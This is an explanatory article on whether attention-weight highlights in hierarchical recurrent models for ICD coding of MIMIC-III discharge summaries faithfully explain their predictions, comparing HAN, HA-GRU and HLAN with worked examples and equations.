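# Do attention weights explain predictions in hierarchical recurrent models of clinical text?

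## Clinical coding, recurrent networks and two meanings of explanation

Hierarchical recurrent models of clinical text are neural networks that process a hospital note word by word, then sentence by sentence, and output diagnosis codes for it. For each code, they compute attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each word or sentence counts. Researchers can easily print these weights over the note as coloured highlights, and those who built the models offered the highlights as explanations of the codes. Since 2019, other researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain predictions at all. Much of the disagreement depends on what an attention weight multiplies and what a person wants from an explanation.

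### Codes and the people who assign them

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary, which condenses the stay into a single document. It usually has sections for the present illness, medical history, course in hospital and plans for afterwards. Clinical coders, who need months or more of training, then translate the record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. In the ninth revision, ICD-9, the code 427.31 stands for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 428.0 for congestive heart failure. Other ICD-9 codes record procedures.

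In the United States, clinical codes are used mainly for billing, and most healthcare payers require them, as Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) note in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. In Scotland, they feed a national dataset that supports health planning, policy and epidemiology. Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated Clinical Coding* that a Scottish coder handles about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes, and that departments usually have a backlog. They also cite a review that put the average accuracy of UK coding at around 83%, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%. These backlogs and errors leave room for a program that suggests codes.

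A bare list of suggestions would not save the coder much time, though, because checking 427.31 against a long note means finding the words that justify it. The hospital's records contain both the codes and the text but don't link them. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, gave this gap as a reason for building a model that extracts supporting snippets. If the program points to "a fib" under the past medical history, the coder can check the suggestion in seconds. According to Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, coding staff resist opaque models, which also run into trouble when external authorities assess them.

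### The task in MIMIC-III

Nearly all the research on this task uses MIMIC, a public set of de-identified intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version most relevant here, which covers adult admissions between 2001 and 2012. The hospital's coders recorded its ICD-9 codes mainly for billing and administration.

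The usual split of the data, which Mullenbach and colleagues published, has 47,724 discharge summaries for training, 1,632 for validation and 3,372 for testing, with no patient in both the training and the test set. Summaries have about 16 codes on average. Mullenbach and colleagues report an average length of 1,485 tokens, while Baumel, Nassour-Kassis and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes*, report 1,947. Part of the gap probably comes from preprocessing, since the first group removed every token without a letter and the second replaced numbers with placeholder tokens.

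Papers report slightly different numbers of distinct codes, though the difference is unimportant. Mullenbach and colleagues give 8,921 in their text (6,918 for diagnoses and 2,003 for procedures) and 8,922 in their tables, and later papers have copied both figures. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), which uses a newer split of the same records, reports 8,929.

For a model, coding means answering almost nine thousand yes-or-no questions about one long document. Most of the answers are no, and most codes offer little to learn from, since around 5,000 of them appear fewer than ten times in the training data. Abbreviations add to the difficulty. Dong and colleagues quote a summary that describes a patient "w/ Hep C, HTN, CKD", where HTN is hypertension and CKD is chronic kidney disease. Wording also varies more for some conditions than for others. Beckh and colleagues examined a subset of MIMIC-III in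 which professional coders had marked the evidence for each code. They found only eight different wordings in the 133 passages marked for hypertension, but 19 in the 20 passages marked for a history of nicotine dependence.

Because many codes are rare, many experiments keep only the 50 most frequent. The hospital's coders may also have left out many codes that the notes would support, so a predicted code that is missing from the reference set may be correct. MIMIC-III covers one American intensive-care population, which is a narrow base for claims about clinical text in general, but researchers still use it. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) tests large language models on MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, and names the limited range of these data as a weakness.

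The usual measure of success is micro-F1. It treats every pair of a document and a code as a separate prediction and pools them all. Precision is the share of the assigned codes that are correct, recall is the share of the correct codes that the model assigned, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model assigns 12 codes to a summary that has 16 true codes, and 9 of the 12 are right. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.56 and F1 is 0.64. Micro-F1 is calculated the same way after adding together the counts from all documents and codes, so frequent codes dominate it. Macro-averaged scores weight every code equally. Mullenbach and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that is perfect on the 500 most common codes and never assigns any other. It would have a micro-F1 of 0.842 and a macro-F1 of 0.052. Their own model reached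 a micro-F1 of 0.54 on the full set of codes, and in 2022 the best published results were still just under 0.60. At that level of accuracy a person has to check the output, and F1 scores don't show why the model chose a particular code.

### From words to one weighted average

A recurrent network reads a text in order, one word at a time. It looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers. At each position, it combines the current word's vector with the hidden state, a second vector carried over from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state. The hidden state at the tenth word is therefore a function of all ten words.

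A simple recurrent network tends to lose information from early in the text. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) addresses this with two sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, which it computes afresh at each word. The update gate sets how much of the old hidden state to keep and how much to replace. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the replacement. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a related design with the same purpose. In the bidirectional versions, Bi-GRU and Bi-LSTM, one network reads from left to right and another from right to left, and the hidden state for each word combines their results. In the phrase "no evidence of pneumonia", the hidden state at "pneumonia" can therefore carry the information that "no" came three words earlier. This is a great advantage for coding, but it also means that a hidden state never represents its own word alone.

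A GRU processes tokens one at a time, which Baumel and colleagues found too slow for discharge summaries, the longest of which had 13,590 tokens in their training data. They also did not want to truncate the notes, since the missing part could contain the evidence for a code. Their model, HA-GRU, therefore processes individual sentences first and then the sequence of sentences, as does the later HLAN.

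That leaves one hidden state for every position, when the model needs a single vector from which to predict a code. It could take the last hidden state, but this favours the end of the text, or a plain average, in which "atrial" would count for no more than "the". Attention is a weighted average in which the network computes the weights itself. In the form that Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks*, use, with hᵢ for the hidden state at position i, the steps are:

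sᵢ = u · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

The first line gives each hidden state a score. The network learns the numbers in W, b and u during training. The tanh function maps each entry of a vector into the range from −1 to 1, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The score is high when the transformed hidden state points in the same direction as u. One can think of u as a description of what to look for. In label-wise attention, each code has its own u.

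The second line is the softmax function, which turns scores of any size into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because of the exponential, a modestly higher score gets a much larger weight. The third line multiplies each hidden state by its attention weight αᵢ and adds the results to give the vector c. The model uses c to compute one number for the code, the logit, and converts it into a probability. If this probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5, the model assigns the code.

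The weight αᵢ applies to a hidden state, although the highlight goes on a word. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, notes that each hidden state in a recurrent network contains a summary of its context, so a weight on one position is indirectly a weight on its surroundings as well. People understandably wanted to read the weights as an explanation, because the model produces one for each position with every prediction and they sum to 1, like shares of a whole.

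### Faithful and plausible

Whether that is a serious problem depends on what the explanation is for. The literature distinguishes plausible explanations, which human readers find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model's prediction depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the most influential statement of this distinction. Bibal and colleagues organise their survey with the same two terms, and research on ICD coding has adopted them. For instance, *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) relates faithfulness to the model and plausibility to human readers.

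Wood-Doughty and colleagues give examples of explanations that have only one of the two properties. A complete account of a prediction in terms of thousands of internal numbers would be faithful, but no clinician could make sense of it. A plain-English summary could satisfy every clinician and still be unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

The harder case for a coder is a highlight that falls on exactly the right words. One of the notes that Dong and colleagues (2021) analyse has "coumadin" and "atrial fibrillation" within about twenty words of each other. Coumadin is a blood thinner, and doctors often prescribe it for atrial fibrillation. Imagine a model that has picked up this association in training and relies on it, so that its probability for 427.31 collapses when someone deletes "coumadin" and barely moves when someone deletes "atrial fibrillation". The largest attention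 weight could still sit on "fibrillation", because the hidden state there can carry information about the drug. The coder sees the diagnosis in yellow, agrees with it and accepts the code. The code is correct and the highlighted phrase does support it, yet as a report on the model the highlight is wrong. (The case is invented. Nobody has shown that a model handled this note in this way.)

No harm is done for that one note. The coder has to establish whether the record justifies the code, and a pointer to the right phrase helps however the model arrived at it. Beckh and colleagues similarly assume that directing the coder to the right stretch of text is often enough. This is a good argument for plausible highlights, and it applies to quite a lot of everyday coding.

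A sensible highlight is not enough once anyone uses it to learn about the model. After a few hundred sensible highlights, a coder will start to trust the suggestions and check them less. Suppose a patient takes coumadin for a blood clot in the leg, and the note reads "no atrial fibrillation on telemetry". The model assigns 427.31 and again highlights "atrial fibrillation", and a coder in a hurry may let it pass. If the coder does catch the mistake and reports it, an engineer who believes the highlight will conclude that the model cannot handle the word "no" and will retrain it on more negated sentences. This leaves the model's association between the drug and the code unchanged. A coder may also reject a correct code because the highlight lands on an irrelevant word, even though the model based the code on good evidence elsewhere in the note.

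Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, add that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's biases. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), whose experiment Bibal and colleagues recount, produced this effect deliberately by training networks on gender-biased data and penalising them for putting attention on words such as pronouns. The networks still used these words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and people who looked at the maps took the models to be unbiased.

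If a convincing explanation can be false, asking people whether it convinces them does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the reasoning they would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-marked answers and better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. To illustrate the problem with user performance, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every highlight was meaningless. The same caution applies to newer systems. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) has a language model quote its evidence for each code. More than 98% of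 the quotations occur word for word in the note, and in the better of two set-ups 74.5% overlap with passages that people had marked. These are good results for plausibility, but they do not show whether the codes depended on the quoted passages.

Testing faithfulness is harder, since nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to hold the explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without vouching for them:

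- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so its explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently, so deleting the parts with the highest weights should change the prediction.

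All of these are open to doubt. Two students can reach the same answer by different methods, and "atrial" and "fibrillation" hardly contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect any method to fail somewhere if it must be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Bibal and colleagues agree, and consider how to measure this an open question.

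Researchers have examined attention weights by analysing them mathematically, asking physicians to judge them, and comparing them with human-marked evidence and other measures of importance. They have also changed the attention weights in trained models, retrained models, and deleted words and sentences. Only some of this work used hierarchical models on clinical notes.

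## The hierarchical models and the highlighted notes their authors offered

*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) introduced HAN, a network that classified restaurant reviews and became the basis for the hierarchical models that code hospital notes. Baumel and colleagues adapted HAN to discharge summaries in 2017 as HA-GRU, and Dong and colleagues extended HA-GRU to HLAN in 2021. All three process text in nearly the same way but differ in how many sets of attention weights they compute, which determines what a coder can see highlighted for a particular code.

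### HAN: one set of weights for the whole text

HAN builds a vector for each sentence from its words, and then a vector for the document from its sentences. Write hᵢₜ for the hidden state at word t of sentence i, which a Bi-GRU computes from that sentence alone. The remaining steps are:

xᵢ = Σₜ αᵢₜ hᵢₜ

gᵢ = the hidden state at position i when a second Bi-GRU reads x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on

d = Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ

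p = softmax(W d + b)

The word weights αᵢₜ come from the scoring and softmax steps described earlier, sum to 1 within each sentence, and are used to produce the sentence vector xᵢ. The second Bi-GRU runs over the sentence vectors, so gᵢ also contains information from neighbouring sentences. The sentence weights βᵢ are calculated the same way, with their own learned numbers, and sum to 1 over the document. The last line turns the document vector d into a probability for each class, such as one to five stars.

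Yang and colleagues compare the learned vector behind the word weights to a fixed question, "what is the informative word", which is the same whichever class the model predicts. In one task, HAN sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and in a question about zebras it gave the largest weights to words such as "camouflage" and "predator". They point out that the network finds these words before it selects a topic. HAN therefore produces only one set of highlights for each document, and these highlights don't separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for another.

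Yang and colleagues tested HAN on six datasets of reviews and questions, with average lengths between 92 and 326 words, much shorter than a discharge summary. HAN beat every earlier model on all six. On Yelp reviews from 2015, it predicted the right number of stars 71.0% of the time, against 67.6% for the best earlier model. Most of that gain came from the hierarchy, because a version with plain averages in place of both attention steps reached 69.9%. Across the six datasets, attention improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points over plain averaging. Yang and colleagues fairly present this as proof that the learned weights help. But the network does almost as well when every word in a sentence counts equally, which suggests that the hidden states already reflect much of which words matter.

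They offered two kinds of evidence that the weights were meaningful. First, they plotted the weights of the words "good" and "bad" across the test reviews. The weights of "good" were mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weights of "bad" showed the opposite pattern. This is better evidence than a few pictures because it covers a whole test set, and it shows that a word's weight changes with its context.

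The second kind consisted of four highlighted documents. One was a glowing restaurant review in which the customer mentions not even liking scallops. That remark received little weight, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the network had used the context to identify the review as positive and had ignored the remark. Low weight alone doesn't show that the remark was ignored, because the second Bi-GRU passes information from each sentence to its neighbours, so the remark could still affect the prediction through their hidden states.

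The paper's general claim is that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". The designers of the clinical models adopted this claim along with the architecture.

### HA-GRU: sentence weights for each code

A review gets one rating, but a discharge summary gets many codes, and the sentence that supports heart failure is rarely the one that supports a collapsed lung. Baumel and colleagues therefore gave each code its own sentence weights. With k for the code, the steps become:

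xᵢ = Σₜ αᵢₜ hᵢₜ

gᵢ = the hidden state at position i of the second Bi-GRU, as before

d(k) = Σᵢ βᵢ(k) gᵢ

p(k) = softmax(W(k) d(k) + b(k))

The word weights αᵢₜ have no index k because all codes share them. The model forms one vector per sentence and then averages these vectors differently for each code. The last line gives two probabilities, one for assigning the code and one for leaving it out.

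To explain a prediction, Baumel and colleagues find the sentence with the largest weight for the code, then the word with the largest weight in that sentence. For code 428, heart failure, they found a line that read "congestive heart failure" and gave an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat). The word with the largest weight was "failure". They note that this was the most relevant word in the sentence across all codes. HA-GRU can therefore show which sentence has the most weight for heart failure, but not which words mattered for that code in particular.

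They trained four models on MIMIC-III, using diagnosis codes only, and tested them on 2,282 summaries from other patients. In one setting the models predicted full codes. In the other they predicted only the first three digits, which merges closely related diagnoses. The micro-F1 scores were:

| Model | Full codes | 3-digit codes |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | 22.25% | 53.02% |
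| Plain average of word vectors | 30.02% | 43.30% |
| Convolutional network | 40.72% | 52.64% |
| HA-GRU | 40.52% | 55.86% |

A convolutional network applies the same small set of filters to every short run of words, here three at a time, and keeps the strongest responses. It was marginally better than HA-GRU on full codes, while HA-GRU was about three points better than the next model on 3-digit codes. When Baumel and colleagues trained on the smaller MIMIC-II instead, HA-GRU led in both settings, with 36.60% against 33.25% for the convolutional network on full codes. HA-GRU was competitive but not clearly the most accurate model, and its explanations were a large part of the argument for using it. Baumel and colleagues wrote that its attention mechanism "provides full transparency for classification decisions".

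Baumel and colleagues supported this with an analysis of errors. In one note, the model wrongly assigned code 331, which covers degenerative brain diseases, and gave the most weight to the sentence "alzheimer's dementia." The sentence was relevant, but it appeared under past medical history, and the hospital's coders had not coded it for this stay. They reported that many of the false positives had the same cause and suggested that a future model should also take account of a note's sections.

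For a patient with cellulitis, a skin infection, HA-GRU put its largest sentence weight for code 682 on a passage containing "right lower extremity cellulitis prior to admission", but it didn't predict the code. Baumel and colleagues found many such misses and took them as a sign that the sentence weights worked, since the model had found the right passage and failed only at the last step. They thought it reasonable that the model preferred more common codes. But HA-GRU decides on each code separately, so predicting a common code doesn't exclude a rare one. A code's rarity can matter only through training, and recall did fall steeply for rarer codes.

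If attention is good at finding the relevant passage, it is useful to a coder. But the cellulitis case shows that a large weight does not indicate that the passage counted in favour of the code, because the model did not assign the code. The sentence weights for each code sum to 1, so some sentence must have the largest weight for each of the 1,047 three-digit codes, including the great majority that have nothing to do with the patient. The same cellulitis sentence was linked to two codes that the model wrongly assigned, diabetes and chronic ischaemic heart disease, though the part that Baumel and colleagues quote mentions neither.

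### HLAN: word and sentence weights for each code

Dong and colleagues removed the remaining restriction by giving each code its own word weights too:

xᵢ(k) = Σₜ αᵢₜ(k) hᵢₜ

gᵢ(k) = the hidden state at position i when the second Bi-GRU reads x₁(k), x₂(k), x₃(k) and so on

d(k) = Σᵢ βᵢ(k) gᵢ(k)

p(k) = σ(w(k) · d(k) + b(k))

In HLAN, all codes still share only the hidden states hᵢₜ of the words, which are the same for heart failure and for atrial fibrillation. After that, the model has a separate vector for each pair of sentence and code. The sigmoid function σ turns the logit into a probability.

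This takes a lot of computation because the second Bi-GRU has to process a different series of sentence vectors for each code. HLAN splits a note into up to 100 pieces, which makes up to 5,000 sentence vectors per note for 50 codes and almost 900,000 for the full set of 8,921. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory on the full set with both HLAN and their own version of HA-GRU, so HAN was the only one of the three hierarchical models they could train on it. They recommend HLAN for 50 codes or fewer on a single graphics card with 12 GB of memory. All of HLAN's published highlights therefore concern either the 50 most frequent codes or a set of 20 codes for patients at high risk from COVID-19. There are none for the thousands of rare codes, where a coder might need the most help.

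On the 50 most frequent codes HLAN was the most accurate of the six models that Dong and colleagues compared. These are averages over ten training runs for the three hierarchical models:

| Model | Word weights | Sentence weights | Micro-F1, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | One set for all codes | One set for all codes | 59.4% |
| HA-GRU | One set for all codes | Separate for each code | 57.2% |
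| HLAN | Separate for each code | Separate for each code | 64.1% |

A plain convolutional network scored 62.4%, and CAML, the convolutional network with label-wise attention from Mullenbach and colleagues, scored 60.7%. A Bi-GRU without hierarchy or attention scored 51.2%. HLAN missed more codes than the plain convolutional network, but the codes it assigned were correct more often, with a precision of 72.9% against 55.6%. The ranking changed with the data. On the 20 COVID-19 codes, the convolutional network scored 78.3% and HLAN 74.6%, and on the full set, HAN scored 40.7% and CAML 51.7%.

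HA-GRU did slightly worse than HAN on the 50 codes, even though it has sentence weights for each code and HAN does not. Its results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 2.8 points), so the gap may be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that weights that look more specific make a better model.

Another result from Dong and colleagues affects how one should read the highlights. They divided notes in two ways, either using a program to find real sentences or cutting the text into 25-token chunks regardless of punctuation. The chunks gave a higher micro-F1, 64.0% against 61.4% for otherwise identical versions of HLAN. They think this is because dividing by real sentences loses more text. The model accepts at most 25 tokens per sentence and 100 sentences per note and discards the rest, and short sentences leave some of that space unused, while chunks fill it.

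In the more accurate version of HLAN, a highlighted "sentence" is an arbitrary stretch of 25 tokens. One begins in a patient's medication list, continues through the discharge diagnosis and ends with the mention of the patient's death. The version that uses real sentences also cuts them off. In the same note, a line of past medical history stops at "social history non", just before "contributory".

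### One note under three models

To compare explanations, Dong and colleagues took a random note, number 24 in their dataset, and printed each model's largest weights for two correct codes, 427.31 (atrial fibrillation) and 428.0 (congestive heart failure). The patient had both conditions and died after a colon perforation.

HAN has one set of highlights for both codes. It gave its largest chunk weight, 0.34, to the past medical history. Within that chunk, "fib" (from "a fib") received 0.37, "many" (from "many years ago") 0.28 and "chf", the abbreviation for congestive heart failure, 0.21. HAN assigned atrial fibrillation but missed heart failure, so a coder would have seen "chf" highlighted in a note for which the model had rejected that diagnosis.

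HA-GRU also assigned atrial fibrillation and missed heart failure. For atrial fibrillation, it put a weight of 0.62 on the chunk with the discharge diagnosis, and within that chunk it put 0.94 on "fibrillation" and 0.06 on "coumadin". The word weights are the same for every code, even though they seem to explain this one well. The same chunk also mentions a cardiac arrest and the perforated colon. If HA-GRU had assigned a code for the perforation based on this chunk, the highlighted word would still have been "fibrillation".

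Under the model's equations, the sentence vector for this chunk consists almost entirely of the hidden states at "fibrillation" and "coumadin". Any information about the colon that the model passes on from this chunk has to be carried in those two vectors. The design of a model with shared word weights therefore allows a highlighted word to stand in for its neighbours.

HLAN assigned both codes and produced by far the cleanest highlights. For atrial fibrillation, it gave a weight of 1.0 to "atrial" in the discharge diagnosis and 1.0 to "fib" in the past medical history. For heart failure, it gave 1.0 to "chf". It learned these abbreviations from the notes and codes alone, since its input did not include the codes' names. Dong and colleagues concluded that, of the models they compared, HLAN offers the most comprehensive explanations. That seems right for this note if "comprehensive" means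 pointing to suitable words for each code.

It is harder to tell whether HLAN's weights also explain its predictions more accurately. HLAN has separate word weights for each code, so unlike HA-GRU, it doesn't have to draw the evidence for all codes from the same few positions. But the weight of 1.0 on "atrial" still applies to a hidden state, which may also carry information from "coumadin" in the same chunk.

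For heart failure, the highlighted words included "ef" (ejection fraction), "pressor" (a drug that raises blood pressure) and "extremities", which Dong and colleagues regard as correlated with the diagnosis. They consider other highlighted words, such as "age" and "drugs", too general to have a direct connection with either disease. They suggest the cause is the softmax function, which tends to put nearly all the weight in a sentence on one or two words. The weights in each sentence must add up to 1, so some words receive weight even when none are relevant.

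### From weights to colours

The colours on a note highlighted by HLAN show adjusted attention weights. A word's share of the whole note is its word weight multiplied by the weight of its sentence, and for each code these products sum to 1. Most would be too small to see, so Dong and colleagues multiply them by 5 and cap the result at 1.

In the version with real sentences, the past medical history had a sentence weight of 0.8 for heart failure, and its words "chf" and "ef" had word weights of 0.888 and 0.112. Their shares of the note's total weight are 0.71 and 0.09, a ratio of about eight to one. After the multiplication and the cap, "chf" appears at 1 and "ef" at 0.45, so "ef" looks almost half as important as "chf". A word with a weight of 1 also gets the deepest colour in any sentence with a weight of at least 0.2, though separate columns beside the note show the sentence weights.

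Yang and colleagues had made a similar adjustment for HAN. They multiplied the word weight by the square root of the sentence weight so that important words in unimportant sentences would remain visible. These choices are sensible for a display, but a coder who takes the depth of colour as a measure of importance is relying on a number that the designers adjusted for legibility and that the model does not use in its prediction.

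### Wrong codes with good highlights

Dong and colleagues also examined HLAN's false positives, which are codes it assigned that the hospital's coders had not. They showed a selection, with the highlights, to an experienced clinician to find out what might have gone wrong. Some of the five cases they print are much more informative than others.

In the first, HLAN assigned atrial fibrillation and highlighted "afib" or "fibrillation" in three places, one of which records that the patient had new atrial fibrillation and started taking coumadin. The hospital's coders probably missed the code. The second is similar. The model assigned hypertension and highlighted "htn" in the past medical history. In both cases, a coder can use the highlighted text to confirm the diagnosis, whether or not the model relied on that text.

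The third case concerns a patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer, for whom HLAN assigned a code for cancer that has spread to the lung. It highlighted "metastatic" with a weight of 1.0 in three sentences. Dong and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a false association in training. They found 661 summaries that contained both "lung" and a form of "metastasis", compared with 94 for "pancreatic" and "metastasis", which gives the idea independent support. They could easily have gone further by deleting "metastatic" from the note and checking whether the probability of the lung code fell.

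In the fourth, HLAN assigned primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare disease of the blood vessels in the lungs, to a patient with ordinary high blood pressure. The highlighted words were "htn", "elev" and "lipids", and Dong and colleagues explain the error as a confusion between types of hypertension. That may be right, but the largest weight in both highlighted sentences was on "lipids", at 0.66 and 0.52, while "htn" received only 0.18 and 0.28. High blood fats are not a type of hypertension. Anyone who sees three highlighted words and a wrong code will naturally pick the word that explains the error.

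In the last and oddest case, HLAN assigned unspecified neutropenia, a shortage of a type of white blood cell, when the hospital had coded the drug-induced form. The largest weights were on "local", on part of the placeholder for an oncologist's name, and on "calcium". The word "neutropenia" was in the note, but preprocessing had cut it off, so the model never received it. The model may have predicted the condition from signs of cancer treatment, since chemotherapy often causes neutropenia. The word "chemotherapy" had a noticeable weight, but the printed table left out its sentence, whose weight of 0.09 was just under the threshold of 0.1. Readers would not have known about the missing text or this sentence if the authors had not investigated further.

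Dong and colleagues conclude that such highlights can help coders check suggestions and help engineers repair the system, and could build trust in the model. The first two cases support the claim about coders well. The claim about engineers depends on the highlights being faithful, which none of the five cases tests.

### Similar claims in other clinical models

Researchers made comparable claims for recurrent models with attention elsewhere in medicine. In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on two weeks of intensive-care data from MIMIC-III to predict the next day's sepsis, heart attacks and use of the antibiotic vancomycin. The inputs were clinical variables rather than notes, and the attention weights applied to points in time. They wrote that the resulting maps showed when the inputs most influenced the predictions,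 which is a strong claim about faithfulness.

Their maps also suggested that the models attended to variables that stood in for the clinicians' own decisions. A model that predicts an antibiotic from signs that a doctor already suspects an infection is little help to that doctor. This reliance on clinicians' decisions is an important discovery about the models if the maps are faithful, but otherwise it is a guess that needs checking by other means.

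*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, a 2021 study, describes a system that highlights words whose attention weight exceeds a threshold. Its designers proposed showing the highlighted words to new coders as training material. They also expected the weights to reveal which words coders focus on when they assign a code. But the weights come from a model that learned to match diagnoses to codes, and two coders, or a coder and a model, can arrive at the same code from different words.

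In *Improved Patient Classification with Hierarchical Language Model Pretraining over Clinical Notes*, Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai used a hierarchical recurrent network to predict discharge diagnoses from MIMIC-III notes. They identified the words behind a prediction with an attribution technique, which traces a network's output back to its inputs. They found that the context near a word was important as well as the word itself, as one would expect if a hidden state carries information from the surrounding words.

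*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, 2019) raised early doubts about attention in clinical text. Across two collections of medical records and four prediction tasks, models needed attention over the notes to achieve competitive accuracy, but it was much less clear whether the weights gave meaningful support for the predictions. The gain in accuracy therefore justifies including attention in a model, but it is weak evidence that the highlighted text explains a prediction.

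### The limits of chosen examples

The highlighted notes were useful for finding errors. Baumel and colleagues noticed that many false positives came from past medical history, and Dong and colleagues found codes that the hospital had probably missed. Neither finding depends on the weights being faithful, because anyone can read the note and confirm that "alzheimer's dementia" appears under past medical history, or that the patient had atrial fibrillation.

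The examples do not show that the highlighted text caused the predictions. If HA-GRU assigned code 331 *because* of the sentence about dementia, it would have been less likely to assign the code without that sentence. The example does not include a run of the model with the sentence removed. Perhaps the note also listed a dementia drug, and the model relied on that.

Dong and colleagues rightly chose their comparison note at random, but it was only one of the 1,730 notes in the test set. They describe their false positives as representative without saying how they picked them. Nobody counted how often the highlights fell on words like "age" and "drugs" and how often on words like "chf". A count would at least show how plausible the highlights usually are.

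Implausible highlights don't show whether attention explains a prediction either. Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding*, report a case in which their model correctly assigned the code for tube feeding while highlighting text about antibiotics, a breathing tube and a transfer out of intensive care. They judged that the highlighted text gave no meaningful explanation. The highlights could still be faithful, since a patient on a breathing tube often needs tube feeding and the model might have learned to infer one from the other. Or the model might have used a mention of feeding elsewhere, in which case the highlights would look the same but be wrong.

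### From recurrent networks to later coding models

Liu and colleagues kept HLAN's two levels of label-wise attention but replaced its recurrent networks with a transformer, which processes all the words in a passage at once and relates each one to all the others. Their model, HiLAT, splits a discharge summary into ten chunks of 510 tokens, computes a vector for each chunk and code, and combines the vectors across chunks. It reached a micro-F1 of 73.5% on the 50 most frequent codes, compared with HLAN's 64.1%.

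HiLAT's performance depended heavily on the choice of transformer. It scored only 57.0% with one pretrained on general clinical text, and did best with a different transformer that Liu and colleagues had trained further on all the notes in MIMIC-III. Accuracy fell by 8.9 points when they replaced chunk-level attention with a plain average of the chunks, but by only 0.7 when they instead took the largest value of each entry across the chunks. Like HLAN, HiLAT ran out of memory on the full set of codes.

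They are more careful than their predecessors about what the highlights mean. They describe them as a potential tool for checking the "face validity" of predictions, which is close to what other authors call plausibility. They acknowledge the dispute over attention as explanation and call for an objective evaluation of the highlights. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they repeat the earlier claim that the weights highlight the text that influenced the assignment of codes.

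Hierarchical models had already stopped performing best by the time HLAN appeared. The comparison in Liu and colleagues includes LAAT, a 2020 model that runs a single Bi-LSTM over the whole document and applies label-wise attention directly to the words. It scored 71.5% on the same 50 codes, about seven points more than HLAN. A hierarchical LSTM from 2017 with label-wise attention scored 53.2%. Splitting a note into sentences had made recurrent networks faster on long documents, but it was evidently not necessary for accuracy.

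By 2026 transformers had largely replaced recurrent networks in new coding models, although convolutional networks remained in use. Label-wise attention has outlasted the encoders it was first designed for. In *Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Text Classification*, a 2024 comparison from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Metzner, Gao and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network, two recurrent networks and a transformer. They found that starting from pretrained information about the codes improved accuracy, as did using the hierarchy of the codes, with smaller gains on larger datasets. *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, from 2022, added label attention to a transformer specifically to explain its output. The newest systems are large language models that generate the codes as text, and some, like the one in *From Documents to Spans*,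 quote passages from the note as evidence instead of displaying weights.

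## What the equations say about the weights

In the last layer of HLAN, each sentence adds a definite amount to the logit of a code, and the attention weight is only one of the two numbers that determine this amount.

### The logit as a sum over sentences

With z for the logit, w for the code's output vector and b for its bias (a learned constant), and leaving out the index for the code, HLAN's last step is:

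z = w · d + b, where d = Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ

The dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so

z = Σᵢ βᵢ (w · gᵢ) + b = Σᵢ βᵢ rᵢ + b

Here rᵢ = w · gᵢ is the projection of sentence i's hidden state onto the output vector, and βᵢ rᵢ is the sentence's contribution to the logit. The formula is exact. The weight βᵢ lies between 0 and 1, but rᵢ can have any size and either sign, so the weight alone does not determine the size or sign of the contribution. The same holds for the difference between HA-GRU's score for assigning a code and its score for leaving it out.

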